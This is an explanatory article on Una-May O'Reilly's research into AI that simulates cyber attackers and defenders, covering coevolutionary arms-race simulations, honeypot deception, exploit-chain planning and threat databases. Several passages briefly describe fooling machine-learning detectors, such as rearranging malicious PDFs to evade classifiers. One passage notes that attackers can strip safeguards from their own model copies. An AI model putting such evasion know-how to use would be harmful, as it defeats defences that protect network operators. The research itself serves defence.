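# Una-May O'Reilly's public views on adversarial intelligence and AI in cyber security

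## What O'Reilly means by adversarial intelligence

Una-May O'Reilly is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who builds artificial intelligence (AI) that imitates people attacking and defending computer networks. Companies and governments have long hired red teams to attack their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. O'Reilly wants a computer to do part of that work with some of the judgement of a skilled human. She calls the human skill "adversarial intelligence" and the attempt to reproduce it in a machine "artificial adversarial intelligence".

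O'Reilly earned a doctorate at Carleton University in Ottawa in 1995 and a year later joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the predecessor of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), according to the biography on her laboratory's website, MIT CSAIL's *Una-May O'Reilly*. For her doctorate, she tried to evolve computer code, which Woods (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Adversarial Intelligence, and Cybersecurity*, describes as generating many versions of a program, keeping the better ones, varying those and repeating the process. A later project on tax avoiders and auditors turned her attention to adversaries. She leads a group that has been called ALFA (Anyscale Learning For All) since 2013. Most of its money comes from the US government, including the military research agency DARPA, as she acknowledges in her research statement, *Una-May O'Reilly*.

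In the same statement, O'Reilly says that she coined the term "Artificial Adversarial Intelligence". The titles of her talks roughly date the term. In 2018 she was lecturing on "Computer Systems Arms Races". The term first appears in *Old News*, ALFA Group's list of its own events, as the title of a January 2019 talk in Honolulu.

### The public record

The record of O'Reilly's public views is small and uneven. The earliest substantial item is a March 2019 panel at a workshop of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Their published account, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), is a summary by rapporteurs, so almost everything in it is paraphrased.

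O'Reilly's own words appear at length in three pieces from 2025. The best known is an interview, MIT News' *3 Questions*, which a copy on the alumni website, MIT's *3 Questions* (2025), dates to January 29. The interview is edited, and one of O'Reilly's sentences is worded slightly differently in an answer and under the photograph, so no conclusion should depend on a single word. Woods's profile, published in July for CSAIL Alliances, the laboratory's programme for companies, mixes quotation with paraphrase. The third piece, Mokslo Lietuva's *AI Can Help Address Tremendous Challenges in the World Today*, is an interview given before a conference in Lithuania. It dates the conference only to "this October", but a notice from Kaunas University of Technology, KTU's *October conference to explore future manufacturing, quantum and AI* (2025), announces the same event for October 9 and 10, 2025.

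Two videos have much less written documentation. O'Reilly spoke to the technology site ZDNet in April 2020, and MIT CSAIL's *The status of artificial adversarial intelligence* (2020) announced the recording in one sentence. Forbes' *Una-May O'Reily On Cybersecurity And "Adversarial Intelligence"* (2024), a video released in July 2024, misspells her name in the title and has only a very general summary. These notices show that O'Reilly spoke and roughly on what subject, but not what she argued.

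In a short abstract for *Artificial Adversarial Intelligence*, her keynote at a 2022 cyber security workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), O'Reilly wrote that machine learning lets her group simulate cyber activity and draw on written records of threats and remedies. Her abstract for a 2023 ICML workshop is more revealing because she turned to a different kind of target.

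### The definition

O'Reilly gives her fullest definition in the MIT News interview. After describing several sorts of hacker, she defines adversarial intelligence as the "specialized, nefarious intelligence that these attackers marshal". Attackers make technical tools for breaking into code and choose the one that suits the target. Their attacks have several steps, and at each one they learn something, add it to their picture of the situation and decide what to do next. The most sophisticated may also pick a target for strategic reasons, work so slowly that defences don't detect them, and plant evidence that points to another hacker.

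Learning at each step is the most important part of adversarial intelligence in this sense. A fixed list of commands runs the same way regardless of the results, even if it has many steps and uses excellent tools. A capable intruder who discovers that a stolen password opens the mail server but not the payroll system uses that information to change the plan.

The word "nefarious" limits this definition to attackers, which is narrower than O'Reilly's usage elsewhere. In her research statement, she describes adversarial intelligence as "the thinking underlying adversarial behavior", which draws on planning, learning, technical skill and expert knowledge, and she doesn't limit it to one side. MIT CSAIL describes it as developing through learning and adapting in contests of offence and defence. O'Reilly spoke to Mokslo Lietuva about competition in general, with one side attacking and the other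 defending. Even in the MIT News interview, she goes on to discuss the cartoon pair Tom and Jerry, who both sharpen their skills by competing.

Under the narrow definition, a programmer could write an attacker and judge it by how it performs against an unchanging network. That test is incomplete under the wider definition, because part of the skill is coping with an opponent who is also learning. The wider definition fits O'Reilly's research better. ALFA Group's home page, *Artificial Adversarial Intelligence*, gives the group's aim as replicating the intent, strategy and tactics that appear "when adversaries compete and learn".

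### From script kiddies to state-supported groups

O'Reilly places attackers on what she calls a competence spectrum. Script kiddies, at the bottom, try well-known exploits (ready-made ways of using a flaw) and malware on many devices, hoping to hit a poorly maintained one. Cyber mercenaries, in the middle, are better organised and funded, and target companies with ransomware or extortion. The groups at the top, some with state support, can mount "advanced persistent threats", the intrusions that are hardest to detect.

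O'Reilly does not say how much of the definition applies at each level, but her descriptions suggest that all of it applies to the top groups. The mercenaries clearly choose their targets, since they need victims who can pay, and holding a company to ransom takes several steps. She mentions deception and patience only for the top level, though nothing in her account rules them out at lower levels.

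Taken strictly, the definition barely covers script kiddies, who use other people's tools, hardly choose a target and have little reason to plan beyond the first hit. Yet O'Reilly includes them among "these attackers". One way to reconcile the two is to say that script kiddies borrow their intelligence from whoever wrote the exploit. Another is to say that the learning occurs across the attacks as a group. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes denial-of-service attacks this way. These attacks flood a target with traffic until it can no longer serve its users. Attackers drop the versions that fail and modify the ones that work, so the stock of attacks improves even if some of the people launching them learn nothing.

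Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike pointed out at the 2019 workshop that how attackers learn also depends on what they lose by failing. Someone sending fraudulent emails can fail thousands of times, lose almost nothing, and get direct feedback from each success. A careless intruder inside a network may reveal the way in, along with a flaw that nobody else knew about. The intruder therefore has to learn while doing very little that others could notice. That skill is harder to imitate than trial and error, and it belongs to the upper end of O'Reilly's spectrum.

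### AI as attacker and AI as target

At the same workshop, O'Reilly distinguished her field, artificial adversarial intelligence, from adversarial AI. In the National Academies paraphrase, artificial adversarial intelligence is the use of AI to simulate adversarial behaviour in cyber engagements. Adversarial AI, which researchers more often call adversarial machine learning, is the study of how attackers can manipulate machine-learning models and their training process.

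Two cases show where the line falls. Suppose a program surveys a simulated company network, works out a route from a receptionist's laptop to the customer database, and finds another route when the defender closes the first. Here AI is doing the attacking, and the network need not contain a single machine-learning model. This is O'Reilly's field. Now take an example from the panel's moderator, Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Someone alters a few pixels in a photograph of a truck, too subtly for a person to notice, and an image classifier labels it a dog. The AI is the victim, and the trick needs no campaign and no picture of an opponent's network. That is adversarial machine learning. (Lee added that ordinary image compression can strip out such alterations, because they sit in fine detail that the eye does not miss.)

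The distinction holds for these cases, but it separates two roles that can both occur in one attack. Another panellist, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University, described EvadeML, a program that rearranges the contents of malicious PDF files so that a machine-learning detector classifies them as harmless. It searches for these rearrangements by genetic programming, a method that evolves programs. O'Reilly said her own simulation uses the same method for both attacker and defender. EvadeML belongs in both fields because it is an automated attacker whose target is a model.

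In her MIT News interview, O'Reilly discusses networks, devices, newly released software and infrastructure such as water and energy systems. She describes AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, never as the thing under attack. But the interview has added to the confusion because its headline is about exploiting "AI's security vulnerabilities", and the line below it is about agents that expose weaknesses in AI models. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab lists the interview under the wrong field, on its *Adversarial Machine Learning* page. CSAIL made a similar mistake in 2020, when it announced the ZDNet video on "artificial adversarial intelligence" as a conversation about adversarial machine learning.

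The headline would, however, fit other work at ALFA. In an undated profile by Matt Busekroos, O'Reilly explains that malware detectors are deep-learning networks, open to the same kind of attack as image-processing models. Her group studied such attacks on source code and on the binary form in which programs run. In 2019 ALFA Group also listed talks by a colleague, Abdullah Al-Dujaili, on making inputs that fool a model whose workings the attacker cannot see.

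O'Reilly herself has not kept the two fields separate since 2019. In 2021 she gave a talk called "Artificial Adversarial Intelligence: Code Model Attacks and Robustness" at a workshop on adversarial machine learning. In the 2023 abstract of *Adversarial Intelligence Supported by Machine Learning*, she wrote that she typically considers networks as targets, and then proposed to consider foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. At the Lithuanian conference she called generative models an attack surface, according to Vytautas Magnus University's *Lithuanian And MIT Experts Discussed Responsible Innovation*. Her term now also covers attacks on AI, although it still mainly means imitating an adversary.

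The meaning of "adversarial AI" has meanwhile shifted in the opposite direction, and the term is now unclear without a definition. A presentation by the network company Cisco (2026) defines it as cyber attack enhanced by AI, which is close to the reverse of what O'Reilly meant by it in 2019.

### Copying attackers or outdoing them

O'Reilly describes her goal both as replicating human attackers and as finding attacks that designers have not foreseen. She told MIT News that she wants to replicate the intelligence "that human threat actors rely upon", and that her team designs attackers "that can do what threat actors do". In the 2020 paper, O'Reilly and colleagues also set out to replicate the behaviour of cyber adversaries, but they add that knowing what could happen helps designers identify unforeseen attacks. They chose genetic programming partly because it can generate new behaviour blindly,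 with no human example to follow. The National Academies rapporteurs recorded the similar aim of telling designers how robust a network is without simply assuming that future threats will look like past ones.

A good copy would behave like real intruders, using similar tools in a similar order, with similar patience and perhaps similar mistakes. Someone would have to check it against records of actual break-ins. ALFA's early simulation offered little basis for such a check. By O'Reilly's account, it did not need large collections of real-world data. When John Manferdelli of Northeastern University asked whether the simulation's model of the attacker was accurate enough, she acknowledged that the work was at an early stage and did not necessarily reflect all real situations.

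An inventive attacker succeeds if it finds a working attack that the defenders had not thought of, whether or not a human would have attacked that way. Its attacks might work only inside the simulator, but Vorobeychik's experiments suggest that even an unrealistic attacker can help improve a defence. His team trained PDF detectors against an attacker that could change any measured feature of a file at will, and then tested them with EvadeML. One detector became almost completely robust but lost some accuracy on ordinary files. Another stopped only about 70 percent of the attacks. The team then made the training attacker slightly more realistic by preventing it from changing the few features that malicious files need in order to do harm, and the second detector's figure rose to 100 percent. For O'Reilly's practical purposes, then, whether the defence gets better may be a fairer measure of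 an artificial attacker than its likeness to human attackers or its novelty.

Recent reports suggest that defenders most need an artificial attacker that copies existing ones. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarised research released around the Black Hat security conference that August, and found that AI was adding speed and scale without displacing the methods defenders already face. The announcement of a conference session, ONE Conference's *The Evolution of Adversarial AI in Cyber Operations*, makes the same claim about state-sponsored and criminal groups, though an announcement is weak evidence. Lee gave a possible reason in 2019: most attackers want the cheapest option and repeat an attack for as long as it works. This evidence concerns methods, however, and an old method can exploit a flaw that nobody has seen before. O'Reilly told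 MIT News that every software release brings vulnerabilities, some already documented and some novel.

O'Reilly argues for looking further ahead because attackers occasionally switch to a different kind of attack. A bank can keep buying better locks and thicker glass, she told Woods, and still not foresee the thief who steals a password and transfers the money electronically. Ransomware was one such change. In the MIT News interview, she says "we didn't imagine" it while dealing with denial-of-service attacks.

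The two goals fit together if the machine copies attackers' ability to learn and plan rather than their past attacks. A machine with that ability would sometimes do what no human has yet done, just as human attackers do. It would still be hard to know which of its new attacks to take seriously. O'Reilly's working assumption, as the rapporteurs reported it, is that adversaries can replicate anything a security researcher can do, even if they need more people and resources. On that assumption, somebody could eventually use every workable attack the machine finds. Whether anybody would bother depends on the attacker's costs and aims, and a simulation can predict this only as well as it models them.

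## How attackers and defenders drive each other in an arms race

O'Reilly's argument that attackers and defenders push each other into an arms race rests on two assumptions, which she set out at the 2019 workshop, where she presented RIVALS, her group's software for simulating attack and defence. In the National Academies paraphrase, she assumes that each side's performance in an encounter can be measured, and that both sides are intelligent, meaning that they use what they learn from one encounter to change their tactics in the next. Their goals are opposed, so whatever helps one side hurts the other. The side that is hurt has a reason to change its tactics, and if the change works, its opponent then has a reason to change too.

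The argument also holds only if the losing side can respond. O'Reilly's simulated adversaries retreat and fight again, but a factory that cannot update its machines' software may learn a great deal from an attack and still be just as easy to attack the next time.

In 2025 O'Reilly used Tom and Jerry to make the same argument to MIT News. She said the two "lock into an arms race" in which each has to improve when the other does, and that this improvement "goes onwards and upwards".

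Mirai, a network of hijacked machines that criminals used for denial-of-service attacks, broadly fits her description. In their 2020 paper, O'Reilly and colleagues reproduced a chart showing that the network grew before an attack, shrank sharply as defenders repelled it, and grew again after its tactics had changed. They also noted that the number of denial-of-service attacks barely changed over time, although the methods were evolving, and called defensive gains "relative and transient".

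None of this requires AI. At the 2019 workshop, another panellist, David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, made the stronger claim that AI causes such races or speeds them up. He expected attackers to work hard at using AI, which would set up a race to see which side could exploit it faster. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds a similar claim into a mathematical model, in which AI capability accumulates on both sides.

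O'Reilly's quoted words support only the claim about learning. When she told MIT News that agents and defences with machine learning "play out an arms race", she was describing simulations that her team can inspect. The biography for her 2023 talk likewise attributes the complex dynamics of competition to learning from feedback. She came closest to the stronger claim when she told Woods that attackers can use generative AI to prepare "with greater speed, accuracy, and volume". That remark is only about attackers, and it implies a faster race only if defenders also respond faster, since otherwise the attackers pull ahead.

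### The tax project

O'Reilly took the idea from a project on tax. According to MIT CSAIL, the non-profit research organisation MITRE supported work from September 2012 to August 2015 on STEALTH, a program that looked for abusive patterns in partnership taxation. A US partnership pays no income tax itself but passes gains and losses on to its owners. These may be other partnerships, so a long chain of partnerships can disguise a taxable gain.

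Tax evaders and auditors were already in an arms race. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes a tax shelter called BOSS, which the US authorities disallowed. Auditors changed their procedures to detect it, but the new procedures missed a later variant, "Son of BOSS".

O'Reilly told the workshop that, to her team's surprise, nobody gave it any actual data. The researchers therefore could not train a program on past cases. Instead, they wrote the relevant tax rules and a model of auditing as software. One part of the program proposed sequences of transactions, and the software checked whether the law allowed each one and calculated the tax. Another part proposed audit score sheets, which rate how suspicious a set of transactions looks.

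The two sides had opposite scores. If a scheme creates a deductible loss L and has an audit risk s between 0 and 1 on the score sheet, the evader scores L(1 − s) and the auditor scores −L(1 − s). For example, with invented figures, a scheme that creates a loss of $100,000 and has an audit risk of 0.2 gives the evader a score of 80,000. If the auditor then learns to look for one of the transactions in the scheme and the risk rises to 0.9, the evader's score falls to 10,000. The evader would now score higher with a scheme that creates only half the loss but has a low audit risk on the new score sheet.

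Hemberg and colleagues tried the program on a known scheme called iBOB, which artificially raises the recorded cost of an asset so that selling it appears less profitable. Evasion and auditing oscillated, as they had expected. In a master's-level project that O'Reilly co-supervised, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya (2025) replaced both sides with large language models. The tax planner found iBOB and some more effective variants, the auditor adapted, and the two again oscillated.

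Tax was an unusually convenient place for O'Reilly to start because the law determines which transactions are possible and what each one is worth, so a programmer can copy the rules of the contest. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for computer networks, where some of the weaknesses are still unknown.

### How a coevolutionary algorithm works

Both the tax program and RIVALS use a coevolutionary algorithm, a search method that breeds two populations and scores each by how well it does against the other. In the version that O'Reilly and colleagues give in their 2020 paper, the steps are roughly these:

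1. The program creates a population of attacks and a population of defences at random.
2. It selects the better attacks, then makes new ones by altering them slightly and by combining parts of different attacks.
3. It runs the new attacks against the current defences and scores them, for example by their average or their worst result. A good new attack replaces a poor old one.
4. It then does the same for the defences, which face the updated attacks.
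5. It repeats the whole process for a set number of generations.

Running every attack against every defence takes a lot of computation, since ten attacks and ten defences require 100 encounters per generation. Giving each attack a single opponent cuts this to ten, but then an attack may do well just because it faced a weak defence.

The greater difficulty is that every score depends on the opponents. An attack's score can fall because the defences have improved, or rise because they have got worse, whereas a program that searches for the shortest delivery route can measure every generation's routes in miles. The 2020 paper lists several ways this goes wrong. The populations may cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They may specialise in a few opponents, or lose the ability to beat one they used to beat. If one side becomes much too strong, the other gets no useful feedback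 and stops improving.

The usual remedy is some form of memory. RIVALS saves the results of its runs, and a separate component later pits a selection of the saved attacks against the saved defences and ranks them all. A network designer needs this step because the last defence to evolve is not necessarily the best one.

### Dark Horse

O'Reilly and colleagues describe three uses of RIVALS. The first dealt with denial-of-service attacks. The second simulated how malware spreads through a network divided into compartments, and produced strong attacks that the researchers had not identified beforehand. O'Reilly explained the third, Dark Horse, at the workshop.

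Dark Horse simulates the stage of an intrusion at which the attacker controls one machine and is looking for others. The attacker scans the network by sending messages to many addresses to see which ones answer. The defender shows each machine a false map that makes the network look much larger than it is. The map includes honeypots, decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to contact, so any contact with one suggests an intruder.

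The attacker decides how many addresses to scan, how many to scan at a time and in what order. The defender decides how many honeypots to use, how many sections (subnets) the false map has, and how to spread the real machines among the subnets. The score depends on how soon and how often the defender detects the scan, how long the scan takes, and how many real machines the attacker finds.

The 2020 paper says that the system found defences that were much better at detecting scans, but it gives no figures. Those are in the original study. Kelly, DeLaus and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Adapting Deceptive Views and Reconnaissance Scans on a Software Defined Network*, scored the defender as follows:

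25(1 − d/t) + min(25, n) + max(0, 50 − 25h/H)

Here d is the time to detection, t is the length of the scan, n is the number of detections, and h is how many of the H real machines the attacker found. The maximum is 100, and the attacker's score is the inverse.

Attackers and defenders take turns learning, with one side staying fixed while the other adapts. O'Reilly explained at the workshop that real networks and real attackers are not equally agile. Kelly and colleagues simulated this by letting one side evolve for three generations for each generation of the other, and they tried it with each side as the faster one.

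Defences that evolved against a fixed scan scored 83 on average, but when the attacker was also learning, the defender's score was barely above 60.

The best arrangement of the real machines also depended on which side was learning. Against fixed scans, 11 of the 20 evolved defences crowded all the real machines into one subnet. When the defence was fixed and the attacker learned, crowding was consistently the worst choice. In one set of trials with 20 real machines, the evolved scan found all 20 when they were crowded together, 8 when placed at random and 5 when spread evenly.

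Kelly and colleagues explain that a defender facing a fixed scan can put the crowd where the scan doesn't look, but a learning attacker will probably find it. That explanation is incomplete, because the fixed scan still found every real machine in five of the 11 crowded defences. The scoring formula probably accounts for the rest, since a defender who loses every machine forfeits only 25 points and can earn up to 50 for detecting the scan early and often. A company with valuable data on those machines might well prefer a different formula.

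John Manferdelli asked how accurate the attacker model was and what the attacker gains. O'Reilly suggested that better exchange with companies could make the simulation more realistic, and said that some network operators were already interested in seeing what optimised attack and defence look like. Vorobeychik advised judging models by their results. A fair test of Dark Horse would be whether its defences hold up against intruders from outside the simulation.

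The study's more detailed results are less reliable. Kelly and colleagues ran each experiment twice and reported the better run. When both sides learned, the best scan covered 20 times as many addresses at a time in one condition as in the other. But the study's introduction gives the larger number for a faster-learning defender, while its results table gives it for a faster-learning attacker.

The main finding has held up better. In a later study from O'Reilly's group, *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained teams of attackers and defenders in a more elaborate simulation of two nations in conflict. Each side reached higher scores, and kept them for longer, when its opponent did not learn. When both sides learned, their scores fluctuated, with less extreme highs and lows.

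### Endless replies or equilibrium

In this invented example, an attacker and a defender can keep responding to each other without either making progress. The attacker can scan fast or slowly, and the defender can tune the detectors for fast or slow scans. The table shows how many machines (nodes) the attacker maps.

| | Defence tuned for fast scans | Defence tuned for slow scans |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker scans fast | 2 | 10 |
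| Attacker scans slowly | 6 | 1 |

If the defence is tuned for fast scans, the attacker scans slowly and maps 6 nodes. The defender retunes for slow scans, which cuts the number to 1. The attacker switches to fast scans and maps 10. The defender retunes for fast scans, which cuts the number to 2, and the attacker goes back to slow scans. This cycle never ends if each side always makes the best reply to the other's last move.

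An equilibrium exists only if both sides are unpredictable. Let p be the probability that the defence is tuned for fast scans. A fast scan then maps 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p nodes on average, and a slow scan maps 6p + (1 − p) = 1 + 5p. The two are equal when p = 9/13, so the defender should tune for fast scans about 69 percent of the time. By the same calculation, the attacker should use fast scans 5/13 of the time, or about 38 percent. The attacker then maps 58/13 nodes on average, about 4.5, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The average in the endless cycle is 4.75, which is slightly worse for the defender.

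In this example, each reply briefly improves one side's result, and after four replies both sides are back where they started. For lasting improvement, someone has to invent an option that isn't in the table, such as a detector that catches fast and slow scans equally well. Even then, the two sides' scores cannot both rise, because one side's gain is the other's loss. O'Reilly's phrase "onwards and upwards" makes more sense as a claim about skill than about scores. A defender may stop no more attacks than last year and still be more skilled, if last year's attacks would now fail.

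Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, found some evidence for this kind of progress. They used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Each new program had to beat the earlier winners. Over successive rounds, the winners beat or tied with a growing share of human-written programs that they had never faced. There were also 77 percent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles when new programs faced all their predecessors instead of only the latest one. In Core War, however, every program both attacks and defends under the same rules. Hemberg and colleagues' 2025 study is closer to a real network, but they did not test the evolved teams outside the training conditions, so the fluctuating scores don't show whether the teams made real progress.

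In 2019 O'Reilly argued, in the rapporteurs' paraphrase, that the two sides are ultimately matched in capability, so the important question is how to reach an equilibrium in which it is too expensive for either side to do anything but maintain the status quo. In the scanning example, changing tactics costs nothing. Suppose instead that it does cost something, and that the attacker is scanning fast against a defence tuned for fast scans. Switching to slow scans would let the attacker map four more nodes, but the attacker won't bother if the new tools cost more than those nodes are worth. The defender has no reason to change either, since retuning would let the attacker map 10 nodes.

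This equilibrium lasts only as long as costs deter the attacker from adapting. If generative AI makes attacks quicker to prepare, as O'Reilly told Woods, it lowers those costs and the race starts again. So her two statements are compatible if defenders have to keep restoring the equilibrium. This is consistent with the 2020 paper, in which O'Reilly and colleagues wrote that the likelihood of new adaptations by adversaries will never be zero. They also left open what equilibrium means in cyber security. It could be the complete defeat of one side, an attacker's decision to move to a cheaper target, or a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

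### Game theory and the cost of attack

O'Reilly uses an evolutionary algorithm, although the scanning example needs only a few lines of algebra. At the workshop, Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa asked how game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, complements her approach. O'Reilly expected it to be useful but thought that simple theories could not represent the complexity of cyber conflict. She was looking at Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other then responds. Moore replied that the field might not need more complexity, and that identifying the players' interests and costs more clearly could produce useful insights.

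Vorobeychik disagreed that game theory is simplistic. He said that good tools for solving games already exist, and that the hard part is describing the strategies and outcomes precisely. He thought O'Reilly's framework was the right way to do that. O'Reilly added that a genetic algorithm is just as capable of finding the equilibrium if it scores success correctly.

The number of possible pairings in Dark Horse supports O'Reilly's case for using a search algorithm. The options that Kelly and colleagues list allow 48 scans and 25,200 defences, or about 1.2 million pairings. At roughly a minute per encounter, testing every pairing would take more than two years. But the proviso to her claim about equilibrium is necessary, because an algorithm that always picks the best reply to the current opponent would cycle for ever in the scanning example. Dark Horse scored its adversaries by their average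 results, which does not guarantee an equilibrium either.

In the same discussion where Moore advised looking at costs, Wenke Lee said that part of the arms race is making the attacker's job harder. If a defender gets good at detecting fast scans, Lee said, the attacker has to scan slowly, and may move on to an easier target rather than work that hard. O'Reilly agreed, and compared it to running from a bear with a friend, where you only have to be faster than your friend. She said her team was trying to model both sides' costs more accurately to find the point at which a real attacker would give up and go elsewhere.

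In the comparison, the bear still catches someone, so this strategy may shift attacks to other targets without reducing their number. It also works less well against the sophisticated groups that O'Reilly says may choose their targets strategically, because such a group has a reason to keep attacking the same target.

Dark Horse could not find the point at which an attacker gives up, because its scoring formula does not penalize either side for the resources it uses. Adding honeypots or subnets almost always helped the defender. Kelly and colleagues acknowledged that extra subnets would slow ordinary traffic on a real network, and that accounting for this slowdown would produce a balance between security and delay.

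## Anticipating attackers from recorded knowledge

Woods paraphrases O'Reilly as advising companies to always think adversarially. The bank in her comparison, with its better locks and thicker glass, would have been more likely to anticipate the password thief if it had asked how somebody could take its money, not just how to keep robbers out.

This advice is hard to follow for people who have never carried out an attack. O'Reilly's solution is to collect public knowledge about attackers and search it with software. She has not set out the reasoning step by step, but it seems to rest on three assumptions: defenders see only low-level traces of an attack, they can use records of past attacks to infer the plan behind those traces, and they can do so in time to act.

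O'Reilly told Mokslo Lietuva that during an attack, "all you see are the things happening on your computer", not the attackers' planning, their tactics or the weaknesses they are using. For example, a log may show that a receptionist's laptop contacted 40 other machines in an hour, but not whether an intruder is mapping the network or a faulty program is searching for a printer. Hemberg and O'Reilly (2021) likewise wrote in *Using a Collated Cybersecurity Dataset for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that automated security mostly works at this low level. But defenders can partly choose what they see by setting up honeypots. Contact with a honeypot is also a low-level event, but it is good evidence of intent.

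### BRON

MITRE and the US standards agency NIST maintain separate public catalogues of attackers' tactics, attack patterns, types of software weakness and specific vulnerabilities. O'Reilly told Mokslo Lietuva that they were "a real hassle to use", because following an attack through them meant opening many windows, going back and forth and getting lost. Most links also ran in only one direction, so someone who started from a vulnerable product could not simply click through to the tactics that might threaten it.

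Her group therefore combined the catalogues in BRON, an open database named after the Swedish word for bridge. BRON is a graph in which every catalogue entry is a node and every cross-reference is a link that users can follow in both directions. *Linking Threat Tactics, Techniques, and Patterns with Defensive Weaknesses, Vulnerabilities* (Hemberg, Kelly and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version and traces the example path in this table.

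| Kind of entry | Number in 2020 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic (an attacker's aim) | 12 | Discovery |
| Technique (a means to that aim) | 266 | System Network Configuration Discovery |
| Attack pattern | 519 | Network Topology Mapping |
| Weakness (a type of flaw) | 314 | Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor |
| Vulnerability (a specific flaw) | 144,594 | An information leak in a Microsoft graphics component |
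| Affected product version | 219,767 | 15 listed versions |

A security team that worries about intruders mapping its network can follow the path down and check whether it runs any of the 15 versions. Someone who has just learned of the graphics flaw can follow the path up to see why an attacker might exploit it. The project's GitHub page, *BRON*, now also lists defensive catalogues, including MITRE's D3FEND and Engage, so a search can continue to countermeasures. The obvious countermeasure for the flaw is to update the software, and for network mapping it could be the false maps and honeypots of Dark Horse.

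The path is only a hint about where to look. A leak in graphics software has little to do with mapping a network, and the two are connected only because both fall under a very broad weakness, which was linked to 6,624 vulnerabilities.

In 2025 O'Reilly told Mokslo Lietuva that her group had recently connected BRON to a language model. Users could ask for what they wanted in English, and the model would write the database query. The model could also explore the records and interpret them for users. This opens BRON to people who don't know its query language. She also warned in the interview that language models lack deep understanding and that people often fail to check their answers. BRON users can, however, look up the entries and links behind an answer. *Teaching AI to Think Like a Cyber Adversary* (Woods, 2026), a profile of O'Reilly's colleague Erik Hemberg, mentions early experiments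 in which BRON significantly improved the accuracy of AI-written security assessments, but gives no figures.

### Missing links

How much defenders can infer from BRON depends on its links, and many are missing. Hemberg and colleagues looked up the ten vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most often between 2016 and 2019, according to a US government alert. Only four were linked to any tactic, and all four were linked to the same three tactics through the same weakness. A defender therefore couldn't use the graph to tell how an attacker's goals might differ between those four vulnerabilities. Across the whole database, 74 percent of techniques had no link to an attack pattern.

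A missing link between two entries may mean that they are unrelated or that nobody has recorded the connection. Hemberg and O'Reilly tried to predict the unrecorded connections. By May 2021 BRON held 666 techniques and 740 attack patterns. The catalogues linked 157 of the 492,840 possible pairs. They trained classifiers on the wording of the entries, using the 157 linked pairs and an equal number of unlinked ones. The best classifier was right about 80 percent of the time.

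That is much better than guessing, but less useful than it sounds. If the classifier flagged 20 percent of the unlinked pairs in the whole database as linked, it would produce nearly 100,000 suggestions. Some might be real links that nobody had recorded, but experts would have to separate them from the errors.

### ALFA-Chains

Tulla, Vignali and colleagues (2025), in *ALFA-Chains*, used BRON for a narrower task that does not depend on the patchy links to tactics. Their program looks for chains of known exploits that would take an attacker from machine to machine until they reach a chosen target. It starts from a description of the defender's network, so it needs no traces of an attack.

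The user lists the machines, their software and the connections between them, and names a starting point and a target. For each relevant exploit, the program records the access an attacker needs beforehand and the access the attacker has afterwards. GPT-4o, a language model, can help extract this information from written descriptions. A standard planning program then searches for a sequence in which each exploit provides the access that the next one needs.

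The researchers tested the program on networks of 3 to 200 machines (hosts). It found a chain in as little as 0.01 seconds on a network of 20 hosts and in about three seconds on one of 200. They also planted a chain in what they call a realistic firewalled network, which had only three hosts, including the attacker's. The program found that chain and 12 others that the researchers had not known about. They carried out one of the 12 by hand, and it differed from the planted chain only in its last step. The chains were new combinations of exploits that were already public.

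Such a list helps a security team decide what to fix first. An ordinary scan can find more flaws than the team has time to fix, without showing how they combine. In the three-host network, every route to the database server passes through the web server, so closing every way into the web server would break all 13 chains. The team can also restrict what each program may do. When Tulla and colleagues assumed that breaking into any application would give an attacker only low privileges, the number of chains in the larger networks fell from 13 to 7.

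The tests don't show how well this would work for a real security team. The researchers assumed that the team knows its network completely, that the network doesn't change and that nobody responds to the attack. The simulated attacker therefore has nothing to learn along the way, although learning at each step is central to O'Reilly's definition of adversarial intelligence. The labels can also be wrong. On a sample of 100 exploits, GPT-4o labeled every property correctly only 69 percent of the time, so a program that relies on such labels may list chains that don't work and miss others that do.

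### Practice attacks and time to act

O'Reilly also wants AI attackers to give defenders practice, and she told MIT News that they can do this when a team tests its network defences. A practice attack can test things that a list of chains cannot, such as whether the detectors raise an alarm and whether anybody responds.

Others are working on the same idea. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States (PNNL, 2026) described an agent called ALOHA that uses Anthropic's language model Claude to simulate attacks on critical infrastructure. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues more generally that safeguards in AI models will not stop attackers who run their own copies and can remove the safeguards, so defenders need to develop agents that can hack too. It adds that AI makes it worthwhile to attack niche and custom-built systems, which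 attackers used to ignore because they took too much manual work. If so, defenders who rely on public records are unlikely to find attacks on software that only one company uses.

Whether a warning comes in time depends more on people than on computing speed. ALFA-Chains needs only seconds, but people must first report the flaw, catalogue it and describe the network, and afterwards they must install the fix. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Otto (2026) reported three security experts' view that AI is finding bugs faster than anyone can fix them. Woods's profile of Hemberg contains a similar warning that defenders may lose the comfortable period they once had to fix a flaw before attackers used it. The assumption that defenders can act in time therefore looks weaker in 2026 than it did when O'Reilly's group built BRON. But a team that can't fix everything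 has more reason to want a good list of priorities.

### Attacks that nobody has recorded

Hemberg and O'Reilly acknowledged that public threat information is "unfortunately, extracted from historic attacks" and that BRON "adds no new information". But O'Reilly also wants warning of novel attacks.

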